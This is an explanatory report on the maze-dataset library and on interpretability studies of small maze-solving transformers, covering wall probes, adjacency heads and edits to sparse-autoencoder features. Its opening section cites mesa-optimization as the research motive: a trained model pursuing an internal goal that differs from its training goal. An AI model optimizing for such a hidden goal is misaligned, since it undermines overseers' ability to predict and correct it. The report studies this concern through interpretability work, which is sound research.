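# The maze-dataset library and the study of world models in maze-solving transformers

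## Why mazes, and how the library makes them

maze-dataset is a free Python library that generates mazes, solves them, and writes them out as text or images for training neural networks. Michael Ivanitskiy of the Colorado School of Mines and ten co-authors built it to study one kind of network, the transformer, on a task small enough to take apart. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, presented the first version. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, described a larger one, with more ways of making mazes and far more ways of writing them down. As of May 2026 the latest release on PyPI's *maze-dataset* page, from which Python users install the package, was version 1.4.2.

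### The question of internal search

The project began in 2023 at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small teams to research the risks of AI. The team wanted to know whether a transformer that solves mazes searches internally, by following several possible routes some way ahead and picking the one that reaches the goal. The question came from a worry about mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that runs its own optimization process, such as a search over possible actions. That process may optimize for a different goal from the one that training rewarded, and the difference may show only in situations unlike the training data.

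Mazes suit the question because the task is well understood. Standard algorithms always find the shortest path, so a researcher can check each step a model takes. The goal is explicit, and researchers can easily produce mazes that differ from the training mazes in a controlled way. In the 2024 project proposal *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the team, by then called UnSearch, wrote that it believed robust maze-solving requires some kind of internal search. This was a working assumption, and the team also acknowledged that methods developed on toy models are hard to carry over to large language models.

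A transformer works on tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the maze models, it is usually one cell of the maze, such as (1,3), or a delimiter. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. The model has a fixed number of layers, each of which reads these vectors and adds to them. Each layer includes attention heads, which assign weights to earlier tokens and copy a weighted mixture of the information in their vectors to the current position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It outputs one token and repeats the process, so it produces a path one cell at a time.

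This design does not require the network to form a map of the maze. A world model, in the loose sense, is an internal representation that mirrors the structure of the environment. For a maze, that would be a pattern in the network's vectors from which one could recover the positions of the walls. In the stricter sense, the network must also use this representation to produce its behaviour. A network could encode every wall and still choose its path by other means, and even a network that uses its map need not search over it.

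In May 2023, before it had results to report, the team published its hypotheses about what such a model might learn:

- Some attention heads might attend from a cell to its lattice neighbours. The lattice is the square grid on which a maze is drawn, and two cells are lattice neighbours if they share a side, whether or not a wall stands between them. Each cell is an arbitrary token, so the model has to learn from examples that (1,3) lies beside (1,4). Working out which neighbours are actually open to each other in a given maze would take a further circuit, with at least two layers of attention.
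- Early layers might discard dead ends. A recurrent convolutional network trained on pictures of mazes seemed to work this way: at each step it struck out every cell with only one remaining neighbour, sparing the start and the goal, until the path alone was left.
- The model might extend several paths in parallel and select the shortest in its last layers.
- The model might rely on heuristics without any search, for instance by memorizing solutions to patterns that recur from maze to maze.

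The team thought it fairly plausible that its models would learn no systematic search. It also expected trouble telling a sophisticated search from a crude heuristic that works well enough. A transformer with fewer layers than the path has steps cannot trace the whole path at one step per layer, so even a model that searches would have to treat whole corridors as single units, which already looks a little like a heuristic.

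One way to distinguish the possibilities is to change the mazes. A model that searches should handle an unfamiliar kind of maze better than a model that has memorized the patterns of a familiar kind. The team therefore needed fine control over how each maze was generated, but existing packages offered little of it, and nearly all of them produced only pictures.

### How a maze comes about

A connection is an open passage between two lattice neighbours, and a wall is the absence of a connection. Making a maze means choosing a connection or a wall for each of the 2*n*(*n*−1) pairs of neighbours in an *n*×*n* lattice.

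The default method is randomized depth-first search (RDFS). In the source code of maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* module it runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting cell at random, mark it as visited and put it on a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the top item.
2. Take the top cell. If it has lattice neighbours that the walk has not visited, put the cell back, choose one of those neighbours at random, open a connection to it, mark it as visited and put it on top.
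3. If the cell has no such neighbours, leave it off the stack, which exposes the cell beneath it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the stack is empty.

Every connection leads to a new cell, so no loop can form, and by the end the walk has reached every cell. The finished maze has *n*²−1 connections and exactly one path between any two cells. Because the walk continues until it has no new cell to move to, RDFS tends to produce long, winding corridors.

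The user can stop the walk early by capping its depth or the number of cells it may reach. If the user switches off forks, the program never puts the current cell back, so generation ends the first time the walk gets stuck, leaving a single corridor. No cell in the corridor has more than two connections, so a solver only has to choose the direction of its first step.

Wilson's algorithm also avoids loops but removes the bias towards particular shapes. The maze starts as one random cell. From a random cell outside the maze, the algorithm walks at random until it reaches the maze, erasing any loop as soon as the walk crosses itself. It then adds the walk to the maze and starts another from a cell still outside. Every loop-free maze on the lattice is equally likely to result. Each of the 192 such mazes on a 3×3 lattice therefore has a 1 in 192 chance, whereas RDFS favours some over others. The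 intuition, according to the University of Illinois programming course page *Maze Creation*, is that each added walk may have any length, so short early additions do not constrain what comes later.

The 2025 version has two more loop-free generators. Kruskal's algorithm shuffles the list of all possible connections and goes through it once, opening a connection only if no path yet joins its two cells. Recursive division starts with a fully open lattice, builds a wall across it with one gap, and does the same to each half until the pieces are one cell wide. The module also has a function for Prim's algorithm, but the developers have marked it as broken, and it falls back on a variant of RDFS.

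Loops come from percolation, which opens each possible connection independently with probability *p*. Percolation alone can leave parts of the lattice cut off from each other. The library therefore also offers RDFS with percolation, which keeps every cell reachable by including each connection that either method opens. An RDFS maze that fills an *n*×*n* lattice leaves (*n*−1)² walls. Each wall that percolation removes adds one independent loop, so the expected number of independent loops is *p*(*n*−1)², or 2.5 on a 6×6 lattice with *p* = 0.1.

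Loops make a model's answers harder to score. In a loop-free maze, the shortest path is the only one that never doubles back, so each cell in the model's answer is either right or wrong. In a maze with loops, a model may reach the target by a longer route or by a different route of the same length, so researchers have to decide which routes count as correct. Loops also test whether a model can compare the lengths of valid routes, which a model trained only on loop-free mazes has never needed to do.

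### Turning a maze into a task

A maze becomes a task once it has a start and a target. By default, the library picks two different cells at random from the connected part of the maze. The *maze_dataset.dataset.maze_dataset_config* module lets users restrict either endpoint to a list of cells or require it to be a dead end. The dead-end option exists so that the library can reproduce an older image dataset exactly, but a maze with many loops may have no dead ends. In that case, the library either stops with an error or returns fewer mazes than requested. For percolated mazes, it can estimate the share of attempts that will succeed, using a formula fitted to trial runs, and attempt more mazes to compensate, with a 20 percent margin.

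The A* algorithm then finds the solution. At each step, it explores from the cell with the lowest sum of steps already taken and Manhattan distance to the target, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two. Manhattan distance ignores walls, so it never overestimates the length of the remaining path, and this guarantees that A* finds a shortest path.

After generation, filters can remove mazes whose solutions are too short, whose endpoints are too close together, or which are exact or near duplicates of others. Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that exact duplicates hardly ever occur in practice, but this cannot be true for the smallest lattices. A 3×3 lattice has 192 loop-free mazes and 72 ordered pairs of endpoints, so it allows only 13,824 different tasks.

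The library saves each dataset with its random seed, endpoint rules, applied filters, and the generator's settings and source code. If a model fails on some set of mazes, researchers can use this record to work out how that set differs from the training data.

### A 3×3 maze worked through

Inside the library a maze consists of two arrays of ones and zeros. A one at row *i*, column *j* of the first array means that cell (*i*,*j*) has a connection downward; in the second array it means a connection to the right. Rows and columns count from zero at the top left. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrated the scheme in 2025 with this maze:

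```
downward     rightward
 1 1 1         1 0 0
 0 0 1         0 1 0
 0 0 0         1 1 0
```

The first array gives four connections: (0,0) to (1,0), (0,1) to (1,1), (0,2) to (1,2), and (1,2) to (2,2). The second gives four more: (0,0) to (0,1), (1,1) to (1,2), (2,0) to (2,1), and (2,1) to (2,2). The last row of the first array and the last column of the second are always zero, because those connections would leave the lattice. Drawn out, the maze looks like this:

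```
(0,0) - (0,1)   (0,2)
  |       |       |
(1,0)   (1,1) - (1,2)
                  |
(2,0) - (2,1) - (2,2)
```

Eight connections join nine cells, so there is no loop. The arrays have 18 entries, while a full table of which cell connects to which would have 81. For a 10×10 maze, the arrays have 200 entries and the table would have 10,000. A plain list of connections would also be compact, but looking up a single connection in it is slow.

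Suppose the start is (1,0) and the target is (2,0). Their Manhattan distance is 1, but a wall separates them. The path is (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,1), (2,0), which takes seven moves and visits every cell except (0,2). The only fork is at (1,2), where A* compares (0,2) and (2,2). Both are five steps from the start, but (0,2) is at a Manhattan distance of 4 from the target and (2,2) is at a distance of 2, so A* extends (2,2) and never explores the dead end.

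As text, the task falls into four regions. The double arrow below stands for the library's connector token.

| Region | Contents |
|---|---|
| Adjacency list | (2,1) ↔ (2,2) ; (1,0) ↔ (0,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ; (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; |
| Origin | (1,0) |
| Target | (2,0) |
| Path | (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0) |

The adjacency list contains every connection in the maze, in random order. It doesn't include walls, so the model has to infer them from the missing connections. One delimiter token opens each region and another closes it, bringing the whole sequence to 50 tokens. The model trains on all 50, but in a test it receives only the first 41, up to and including the token that opens the path, and has to produce the rest.

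### One token per cell, and the alternatives

Giving each cell its own token makes the model's internals easier to study. Each mention of a cell occupies one position and has one residual-stream vector, so a researcher knows where to look for information about that cell. A tokenizer designed for ordinary language might split "(1,2)" into several tokens and spread that information across them. With one token per cell, however, the model must learn the geometry from scratch, because nothing about the token (0,1) marks it as adjacent to (0,2).

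The order of the vocabulary also matters. In the 2023 version, the first four cell tokens cover the top-left 2×2 block, the next five complete the 3×3 block, and so on outwards. A model trained on 5×5 mazes can therefore take a 3×3 maze as input, with each cell represented by the same token as in training. The model may not solve the maze, though, since the input is much shorter than any in its training data.

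Later versions made the text format an experimental variable. A format has 19 adjustable parameters, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues counted over 5.8 million distinct formats. The notes in the *maze_dataset.tokenization* module describe the main choices. A cell can be one token or several. The first region can list the connections, the walls, or every pair of lattice neighbours, each labelled as connected or walled off. It can also list each pair twice, once in each direction, in case a model treats a passage differently when the path crosses it the opposite way from how it was listed. The path can name every cell or only the forks, which would reduce the solution above to its endpoints and (1,2). It can also be written as compass directions: north, east, south, east, south, west, west. These formats all describe the same maze and route but differ in what the model has to work out.

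For networks that take images, the library draws an *n*×*n* maze as a colour picture 2*n*+1 pixels on a side, so that walls have their own pixels. It can pair a picture of the unsolved maze with one that shows only the solution.

### Speed and limits

The 2025 benchmark ran on a standard GitHub test machine without parallel processing. These are average times per maze in milliseconds:

| Generator | Loops | Up to 10×10 | Larger than 32×32 |
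|---|---|---|---|
| RDFS | no | 2.8 | 131.8 |
| RDFS, forkless | no | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Kruskal | no | 1.9 | 55.8 |
| Recursive division | no | 1.7 | 42.1 |
| Wilson | no | 7.8 | 3,992.6 |
| RDFS with percolation, *p* = 0.1 | yes | 2.8 | 208.0 |

At these speeds a million small RDFS mazes take about 47 minutes. Wilson's algorithm is unusually slow on large lattices, because its first random walks can take a very long time to reach the maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues probably made a slip when they described generation time as growing roughly exponentially with maze size. Their plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line means a power law, and RDFS does a roughly constant amount of work per cell.

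The library deals mainly in two-dimensional rectangular lattices, and its standard dataset settings produce only square ones. The storage scheme could in principle hold lattices with more dimensions or with edges that wrap around, but some output formats cannot handle extra dimensions, and neither the solver nor the plotting tools support wrapping. In a maze with loops, two paths can tie for shortest. A* then returns one of them arbitrarily, and the dataset records it as the solution. A model that gives the other path has also solved the maze, but exact-match scoring against the stored path marks it wrong.

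## Reading the maze out of a single vector, 2023

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) presents the team's first published results on what happens inside a maze-solving transformer. The team trained a range of small models on mazes from the library and examined two of them closely. In the larger one, they could recover most of a maze's walls from one residual-stream vector at one token position.

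### Two models and their mistakes

The smaller model, hallway, has about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 6 layers, with 4 attention heads per layer. It trained only on mazes without forks, where the task after the first step is to follow a corridor. The larger model, jirpy, has about 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers, with 16 heads per layer, and it trained on mazes of varying size with several forks. Hallway learned to predict every token in the sequence, while jirpy learned to predict only the tokens of the path.

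The paper's appendix swaps the two models' parameter counts. Such a transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the length of the residual-stream vector. That gives 1.2 million for hallway (6 layers, width 128) and 9.4 million for jirpy (12 layers, width 256), which agrees with the paper's main text. The team's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, also assigns the counts correctly.

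The team tested both models on 256 unseen mazes of each kind. Each full path that a model generates is called a rollout. These are the results on RDFS mazes, in percent:

| | hallway, 6×6 | jirpy, 6×6 | hallway, 7×7 | jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 24.2 | 82.4 | 36.7 | 29.3 |
| Valid | 37.5 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 29.7 |
| Target reached | 94.5 | 99.2 | 76.6 | 98.4 |
| First step correct | 67.2 | 86.7 | 65.6 | 60.2 |

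An exactly correct rollout matches the shortest path cell for cell. A valid rollout never passes through a wall, though it may double back. A rollout reaches the target if its last cell is the target, however it got there.

The setup does not prevent a model from moving through a wall or even jumping across the maze. On 6×6 mazes, at least 15 percent of jirpy's rollouts and 57 percent of hallway's ended on the target after an illegal move. In some of these, the model hit a dead end and jumped from there to the target. Reaching the target is therefore weak evidence that a model solved the maze. The prompt names the target and every training path ends with it, so a model can end on the target by copying one token.

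Most of jirpy's failures seem to begin at the first step. It got that step wrong in 13.3 percent of 6×6 mazes and failed to give the exact path in 17.6 percent, so if both tests used the same mazes, about three quarters of the failed rollouts went wrong at the first step. Its success rate was roughly the same for short and long paths. This would fit a model that computes most of the route before it moves, but RDFS mazes have few forks, so there are few chances to make a mistake later.

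Jirpy had learned that paths end at the target and that each step follows a connection, but only the first regularity held on 7×7 mazes. The model had trained on mazes that were dense only within a 6×6 part of the lattice. A full 7×7 maze has 48 connections instead of 35, so its adjacency list is much longer. Models that the team trained later, with a different way of encoding token positions, performed far better on longer and shorter inputs. Part of jirpy's failure may therefore come from how it encodes token positions rather than from how it finds a path.

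The hallway model produced exactly correct rollouts only 38.3 percent of the time, even on 6×6 mazes of the forkless type it had trained on. It chose the right next cell 97.3 percent of the time in the middle of a path, but only 71.5 percent of the time at the first step. Picking an open direction at random would get more than half of the first steps right, since a start at the end of a corridor has only one exit. The model had learned to follow a corridor but could not reliably work out which direction led to the target.

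### The Othello precedent

The team adapted its map-finding method from research on Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of legal moves. The model received only the names of squares, not the board. To test whether it still kept track of the board, they trained probes, which are classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal vector. These probes predicted whether a square was black, white or empty.

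Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the vector's entries, misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. They misclassified 27 to 29 percent on an untrained network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could read. Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network.

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda pointed out that the model plays both colours, and found that its vectors encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 61.8 percent for always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised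 Sequence Models*, 2023).

Both groups then tested whether the model used the information. They altered its vectors so that the probes would decode a different board, and checked whether its predicted moves were legal on that board. With unaltered vectors, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors against the different board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the vectors along a probe's direction, the average fell to 0.10.

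### The wall probes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied linear probes to the token that opens the path. It is the last token of the prompt, so attention can bring information from the whole maze description to its position. For every layer *l*, every cell (*x*,*y*) and each of the four directions, they trained one probe *p*, a list of numbers as long as the residual-stream vector *R*. The probe multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold:

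*R*<sub>*l*</sub> · *p*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*, *y*, direction) > 0.5 means that there is a wall on that side of the cell.

A 6×6 lattice needs 36 × 4 = 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for jirpy's 12 layers. A wall between two cells has two probes, one from each side.

The probes on jirpy were most accurate at layer 2 and became less accurate in later layers. The team averaged the accuracy over all positions and directions in 15,000 mazes. In the wider sweep, the team described models with a probe accuracy above 90 percent as having a decodable map. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 2 in four fifths of these models and at layer 3 in the rest. In models that solved mazes badly, it tended to peak later and never exceeded 80 percent. Of the models in the sweep, jirpy had the highest maze-solving accuracy and the highest probe accuracy.

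The paper gives no chance level for these figures, but one is easy to calculate for loop-free 6×6 mazes. Each maze has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, 35 of them connected. Each pair accounts for two of the 144 probed sides, and the other 24 sides are outer walls, which are always present. A rule that ignores the network and answers "wall" at the outer edge and "open" everywhere else gets 24 + 70 = 94 sides right, or 65 percent.

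An accuracy of 90 percent is well above that, though the outer walls inflate it. If the probes get all 24 outer sides right, 90 percent overall means 88 percent on the interior sides, where the simple rule scores 58 percent. At 88 percent, about seven of the 60 possible connections in a maze are still wrong. Even 98 percent would leave an average of one error per maze. An average accuracy above 90 percent is therefore not enough to support the description in the paper's abstract of the probes as reconstructing the entire maze faithfully.

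The 65 percent figure is also a low baseline. Guessing the most common state of each side would do at least as well, because some sides are open more often than others. An untrained network could do better. Even with random weights, attention copies a blend of earlier tokens to the last position. Each cell appears in the adjacency list once for every connection it has, so the blend could indicate how many connections each cell has. A corner cell with two connections, for example, must be open on both inner sides. In Othello, always answering "empty" gives an error of 47 percent, and linear probes on Li and colleagues' untrained network lowered that error by almost 20 points using information that had passed through random weights.

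Ivanitskiy and colleagues published no such control for jirpy. The weaker models in their sweep are a partial substitute, since they received the same kind of input and probes on them stayed below 80 percent. If 80 percent is roughly what a probe can reach without a well-formed map, jirpy's probe exceeded that by more than ten points.

The use of linear probes strengthens the study's result. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself by giving it labels assigned to words at random. On a grammatical task, a linear probe and a nonlinear one both scored about 97 percent. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71 percent and the nonlinear one 93 percent, so the nonlinear probe's success on the grammatical task was much weaker evidence about the network. In any case, memorizing words cannot explain the maze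 result, because every vector comes from the same token.

Even a simple probe can recover information that is available by accident. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt built a simulation in which a random network transformed two hidden coordinates. Once the network was about 100 units wide, linear probes recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. The result does not transfer directly to jirpy's 256-entry vectors, because a maze has 60 facts to recover instead of two, but it suggests stricter tests. One test reverses the probe and measures how much of the vector the facts can predict. Another trains the probes on one kind of data and applies them to a different kind. For example, they could be trained on RDFS mazes and tested on percolated ones.

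The maze prompt states every connection outright, which limits what even a perfect probe could show here. Jirpy has to track which cells are paired and bring all the pairs to one position in a form that a linear probe can read, which takes some computation but no inference about a hidden world. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to infer the board, because captures change squares that the latest move does not name.

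### Neighbours on the lattice and in the maze

A transformer first turns each token into a learned vector called an embedding. In both trained models, nearby cells on the lattice tended to have nearby embeddings, though the correlation held only over short distances. The models probably learned this from the adjacency list, where the two cells in each connection are always lattice neighbours. Hallway was trained directly on this pattern, because it also had to predict the list. Each cell's embedding is the same for every maze, so the embeddings can encode the lattice but not the walls.

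To find components that deal with the walls, the team turned to hallway and used direct logit attribution, which estimates how strongly each attention head pushes the model towards the correct next token. For head *h* in layer *l*, the score is

*C*<sub>*l*,*h*</sub> = average over examples of LayerNorm(*R*<sub>*l*,*h*</sub>(*p*)) · (*E*(*c*) − *r*(*c*)).

Here *p* is the prompt, *c* the correct next token, and *R*<sub>*l*,*h*</sub>(*p*) the head's output, which LayerNorm rescales as it does in the model. *E*(*c*) is the embedding of the correct token, and *r*(*c*) is the average embedding of all the other tokens. The team acknowledged that this average was an unusual reference point. A head gets a positive score if its output points towards the correct token more than towards the average of the rest. It can therefore score well by promoting every neighbour of the current cell, even if it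 doesn't distinguish the correct one.

The scores pointed to several heads in hallway. The team numbered layers and heads from zero. Head 0 in layer 5, the last layer, attends to earlier mentions of the current cell. Head 2 in layer 1 attends to the token that closes the target region. The target comes just before that token, and the team guessed that this head helps a later head find the target.

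Head 3 in layer 5, which the team named an adjacency head, attends mostly to cells one step from the current cell along an open connection. In a sample of 200, a little of its attention fell on cells a longer, odd number of steps away. Lattice neighbours are always an odd number of steps apart, like squares of opposite colour on a chessboard, so some of that attention probably went to neighbours behind a wall.

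In their May 2023 post *Understanding Mesa-Optimization Using Toy Models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues expected such heads to ignore walls. They expected a separate circuit to handle walls by finding the current cell in the adjacency list and then looking up the cell listed with it. The adjacency head does respect walls, but it sits in the last layer, so earlier layers could have done the preparatory work. The finding is therefore compatible with the predicted circuit, but the team did not trace the steps that lead to the head. In the workshop version of the paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), they called their evidence for adjacency heads preliminary.

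Even a perfect adjacency head would not solve a maze on its own. In the middle of a corridor, it attends to both the next cell and the previous one, so another component has to rule out the previous cell. At a fork, it attends to every open branch.

The last method, the Tuned Lens, uses a learned linear map to estimate what a vector from an intermediate layer would become after the last layer. This estimate gives the next-token probabilities at that stage. The team applied the method to the cells on the path in 50 of jirpy's rollouts and added up the probability on connected neighbours and on all lattice neighbours. Probability shifted toward connected neighbours after layer 2, around the point where the wall probes worked best. This is useful support because it comes from other token positions and does not depend on the wall probes.

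### Whether the models use the map

Ivanitskiy and colleagues offered another reason to think the map matters. They trained probes on copies of each model saved at different stages of training. Probe accuracy for jirpy improved fastest when its maze-solving did, while hallway never developed a clear linear map. They compared this with grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen data improves abruptly during training, perhaps because the network has formed a structured representation. They called the evidence for a causal role "suggestive but incomplete".

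"Incomplete" is accurate, since the two curves could rise together without the map causing the improvement. For instance, better attention heads might improve the paths and leave more readable information at the last position of the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes more generally that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

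The team probed the path-opening token, and the model may not use the map found there. The next token is always the start cell, so predicting it takes no knowledge of the walls, and both models got it right in every RDFS test on 6×6 mazes. The map can influence the path only if later positions retrieve it through attention. They may well do so, and a map that is complete by layer 2 would leave jirpy many layers in which to use it. Probe accuracy cannot show whether later positions retrieve the map.

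The comparison with hallway gives only limited support to the conclusion on Ivanitskiy and colleagues' poster that world models do not form in transformers that only need to follow paths. Hallway was also smaller, had half as many layers, and was trained on less varied mazes and a different part of the sequence. Any of these differences could explain the missing map. Hallway had also failed to master the first step, the only part of its task for which a map of the whole corridor would help.

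Failed probes do not prove that a model has no map, either. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) trained a transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80 percent accuracy. Probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfect, and overwriting that information changed the model's top prediction in 99 percent of cases. Similarly, hallway might store the connections in another form or at other token positions, since its adjacency head must get information about open neighbours from somewhere.

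The team found a linear map of the maze in jirpy and an adjacency head in hallway, but did not show the two working together in any one model. This leaves a gap in the paper's account, in which adjacency heads use the map. If anything, hallway shows that a model can follow open connections fairly well without a readable map of the whole maze in one vector.

Likewise, some models in the sweep performed well without a linear map that the probes could find, although the very best did have one. Either such a map is helpful but unnecessary, or those models had maps in a form that wall-by-wall probes miss. Among the settings, only model width and training time seemed even weakly correlated with better performance, so the sweep does little to explain why some models develop a readable map.

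In Othello, changing the vectors settled whether the model used the information in them. The 2023 maze paper reports no such experiment and leaves it to future work. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report that attempts to change the maze models' behaviour along the directions the probes had found failed. They then looked for the connections without probes.

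## Changing the maze inside the model, 2024 to 2026

After the probe-based edits failed, Spies and colleagues turned to different token positions, the semicolons that end each connection in the adjacency list. They used a method that finds features without researchers specifying them in advance. They posted their paper in December 2024, revised it in March 2025 and presented it that year at a workshop on world models at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

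### Stan and Terry

The team trained new models on full 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 mazes, all of them loop-free. It placed both sizes inside a 7×7 lattice, so that every cell token turned up in training. From a large sweep it kept the best model for each of two ways of encoding token positions:

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
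| Width of residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

An attention head turns the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key. It gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. The head cannot distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones without further information, so the model needs some encoding of position.

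Stan has a table of 512 learned vectors, one for each position, and adds the matching one to each token's vector at the start. This table accounts for the whole difference in size between the two models. Terry instead uses rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. Terry can therefore represent "three tokens back" the same way at position 20 and at position 120. Stan has to learn this relation separately for each position, and cannot learn it for positions that its training data never reached. In the sweep, only rotary models could solve any mazes with more connections than those in their training data.

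### How the model records a connection

Each connection takes up four tokens, the last of which is a semicolon. The connection's two cells are three tokens and one token before that semicolon. Spies and colleagues found that some first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to exactly these two positions. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's do this.

Stan's heads divide the cells by chessboard colour, which always differs between the two cells of a connection. Head 3 mostly attends to cells whose row and column numbers have an even sum, and head 7 to those with an odd sum. Head 5 splits its attention between the two cells or takes over from head 7. For the connection (1,2) ↔ (1,3), head 3 picks out (1,3) and head 7 picks out (1,2), whichever cell the list names first. The preference for a colour comes from the match between the semicolon's query and the cells'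 keys, and the preference for recent tokens probably comes from the position vectors. Terry's heads also favour even or odd cells, but only in patches of the lattice.

Storing this information at the semicolon is useful because the model has to record only one pair of cells there. A blend of the whole adjacency list would not preserve which cells belong together.

The pattern breaks down in Stan after about position 100, where the same heads attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A full 5×5 maze has 24 connections, so its last semicolon is at position 96. The lists of Stan's full 5×5 training mazes therefore ended almost exactly where the pattern breaks down, which suggests that Stan never learned to use the later positions properly.

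### Finding a feature for each connection

To see what the heads had written, the team trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors that leave the first layer. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is meant to deal with superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have entries by giving them overlapping directions. The SAE rebuilds a vector *x* as

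*x̂* = *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 is its activation and *b* is a constant vector. In the usual form, training minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the SAE has to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping total activation low. Spies and colleagues set *λ* to 0.01 and used 2,048 features, four times the width of the residual stream. On average about 21 features were active in Terry and 28 in Stan.

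The team then ran the models on the rebuilt vectors to check that nothing important had been lost. The average prediction error stayed the same, at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. This is a weak test for Terry, because replacing the vectors with zeros raised its error only to 8.52, whereas Stan's rose to 8.61. Both models also behaved as before on the rebuilt vectors, which is more reassuring.

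The team first tried to match features to connections by comparing mazes with and without a given connection, but adding a connection can also change the solution, which switches other features on and off. They then used decision trees, which are classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to their inputs. For each connection, they trained a tree on 10,000 examples, half of which contained the connection, to predict from the SAE features at a semicolon whether the connection was present. The features that the tree relied on were the candidate matches for that connection.

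In Terry, one feature was almost always enough to identify a connection. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, each tree used two features, one specific to the connection and feature 1422, which all connections share and which the team described as a generic semicolon feature. A second SAE trained on Stan produced the same two-part encoding.

The next step was to check that the heads really produce these features. From the heads alone, the team calculated the vector that each connection should leave at its semicolon:

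Σ<sub>*h*,*c*</sub> *a*<sub>*h*,*c*</sub> *W*<sub>*h*</sub> *t*<sub>*c*</sub>.

Here *t*<sub>*c*</sub> is the embedding of cell *c*, *W*<sub>*h*</sub> is the matrix that head *h* applies to its input, and *a*<sub>*h*,*c*</sub> is head *h*'s attention to cell *c*. In Stan these vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as the SAE's connection features after the team subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature from each. They chose 0.6 because it gave the best match, but fitting a single number for the whole set of connections is unlikely to produce a spurious match.

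They also patched the heads, replacing a head's output at a connection's semicolon with its average over 500 examples without that connection. This changed the connection's feature. In Stan, each head affected the features for the parts of the lattice it attends to. Patching also had clear effects in Terry, but the heads showed no obvious specialisation. The experiment establishes that the heads help to write the features, but not that later layers read them.

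### Why a probe might miss

Spies and colleagues think Stan's two-part code explains why probe-based edits had failed in models with learned position encodings. Suppose the vector at a semicolon is roughly *αs* + *βe*, where *s* is the generic direction and *e* the specific one. A probe can use any direction along which vectors with the connection score higher than vectors without it, and the best one may well include some of *s*. Moving the vector along that direction then changes the generic part too, and later layers may not have learned to handle the result.

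This is plausible but does not show what went wrong earlier, because the 2023 probes read the path-opening token, and later positions may not get information about walls from that token.

Kniazev and Fijalkow showed with their Sudoku model that probe directions can work for editing if the probe measures the right property. After edits in the middle layers, the model's new top prediction was still a legal placement on the original board about three quarters of the time, so the edits had not simply scrambled the vector.

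### Opening and closing connections

To open a connection, the team set its feature to the highest value seen in a small set of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the input has no semicolon of its own. To close a connection, they set its feature to zero. They rebuilt the vectors from the edited features, put them back into the model after the first layer and had the model generate a path. They ran 200 examples per connection and scored only those in which the model had solved the unedited maze. An edit counted as successful if the model behaved as if the maze had changed in the intended way.

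In one maze from the paper, a wall separates (1,2) and (1,3). With its features unedited, Terry gave the correct path. With feature 250 switched on, it gave the path for a maze without that wall, although the text of the maze had not changed. The model's route depends on the feature and changes as the feature's supposed meaning predicts, which is the kind of evidence the 2023 study lacked.

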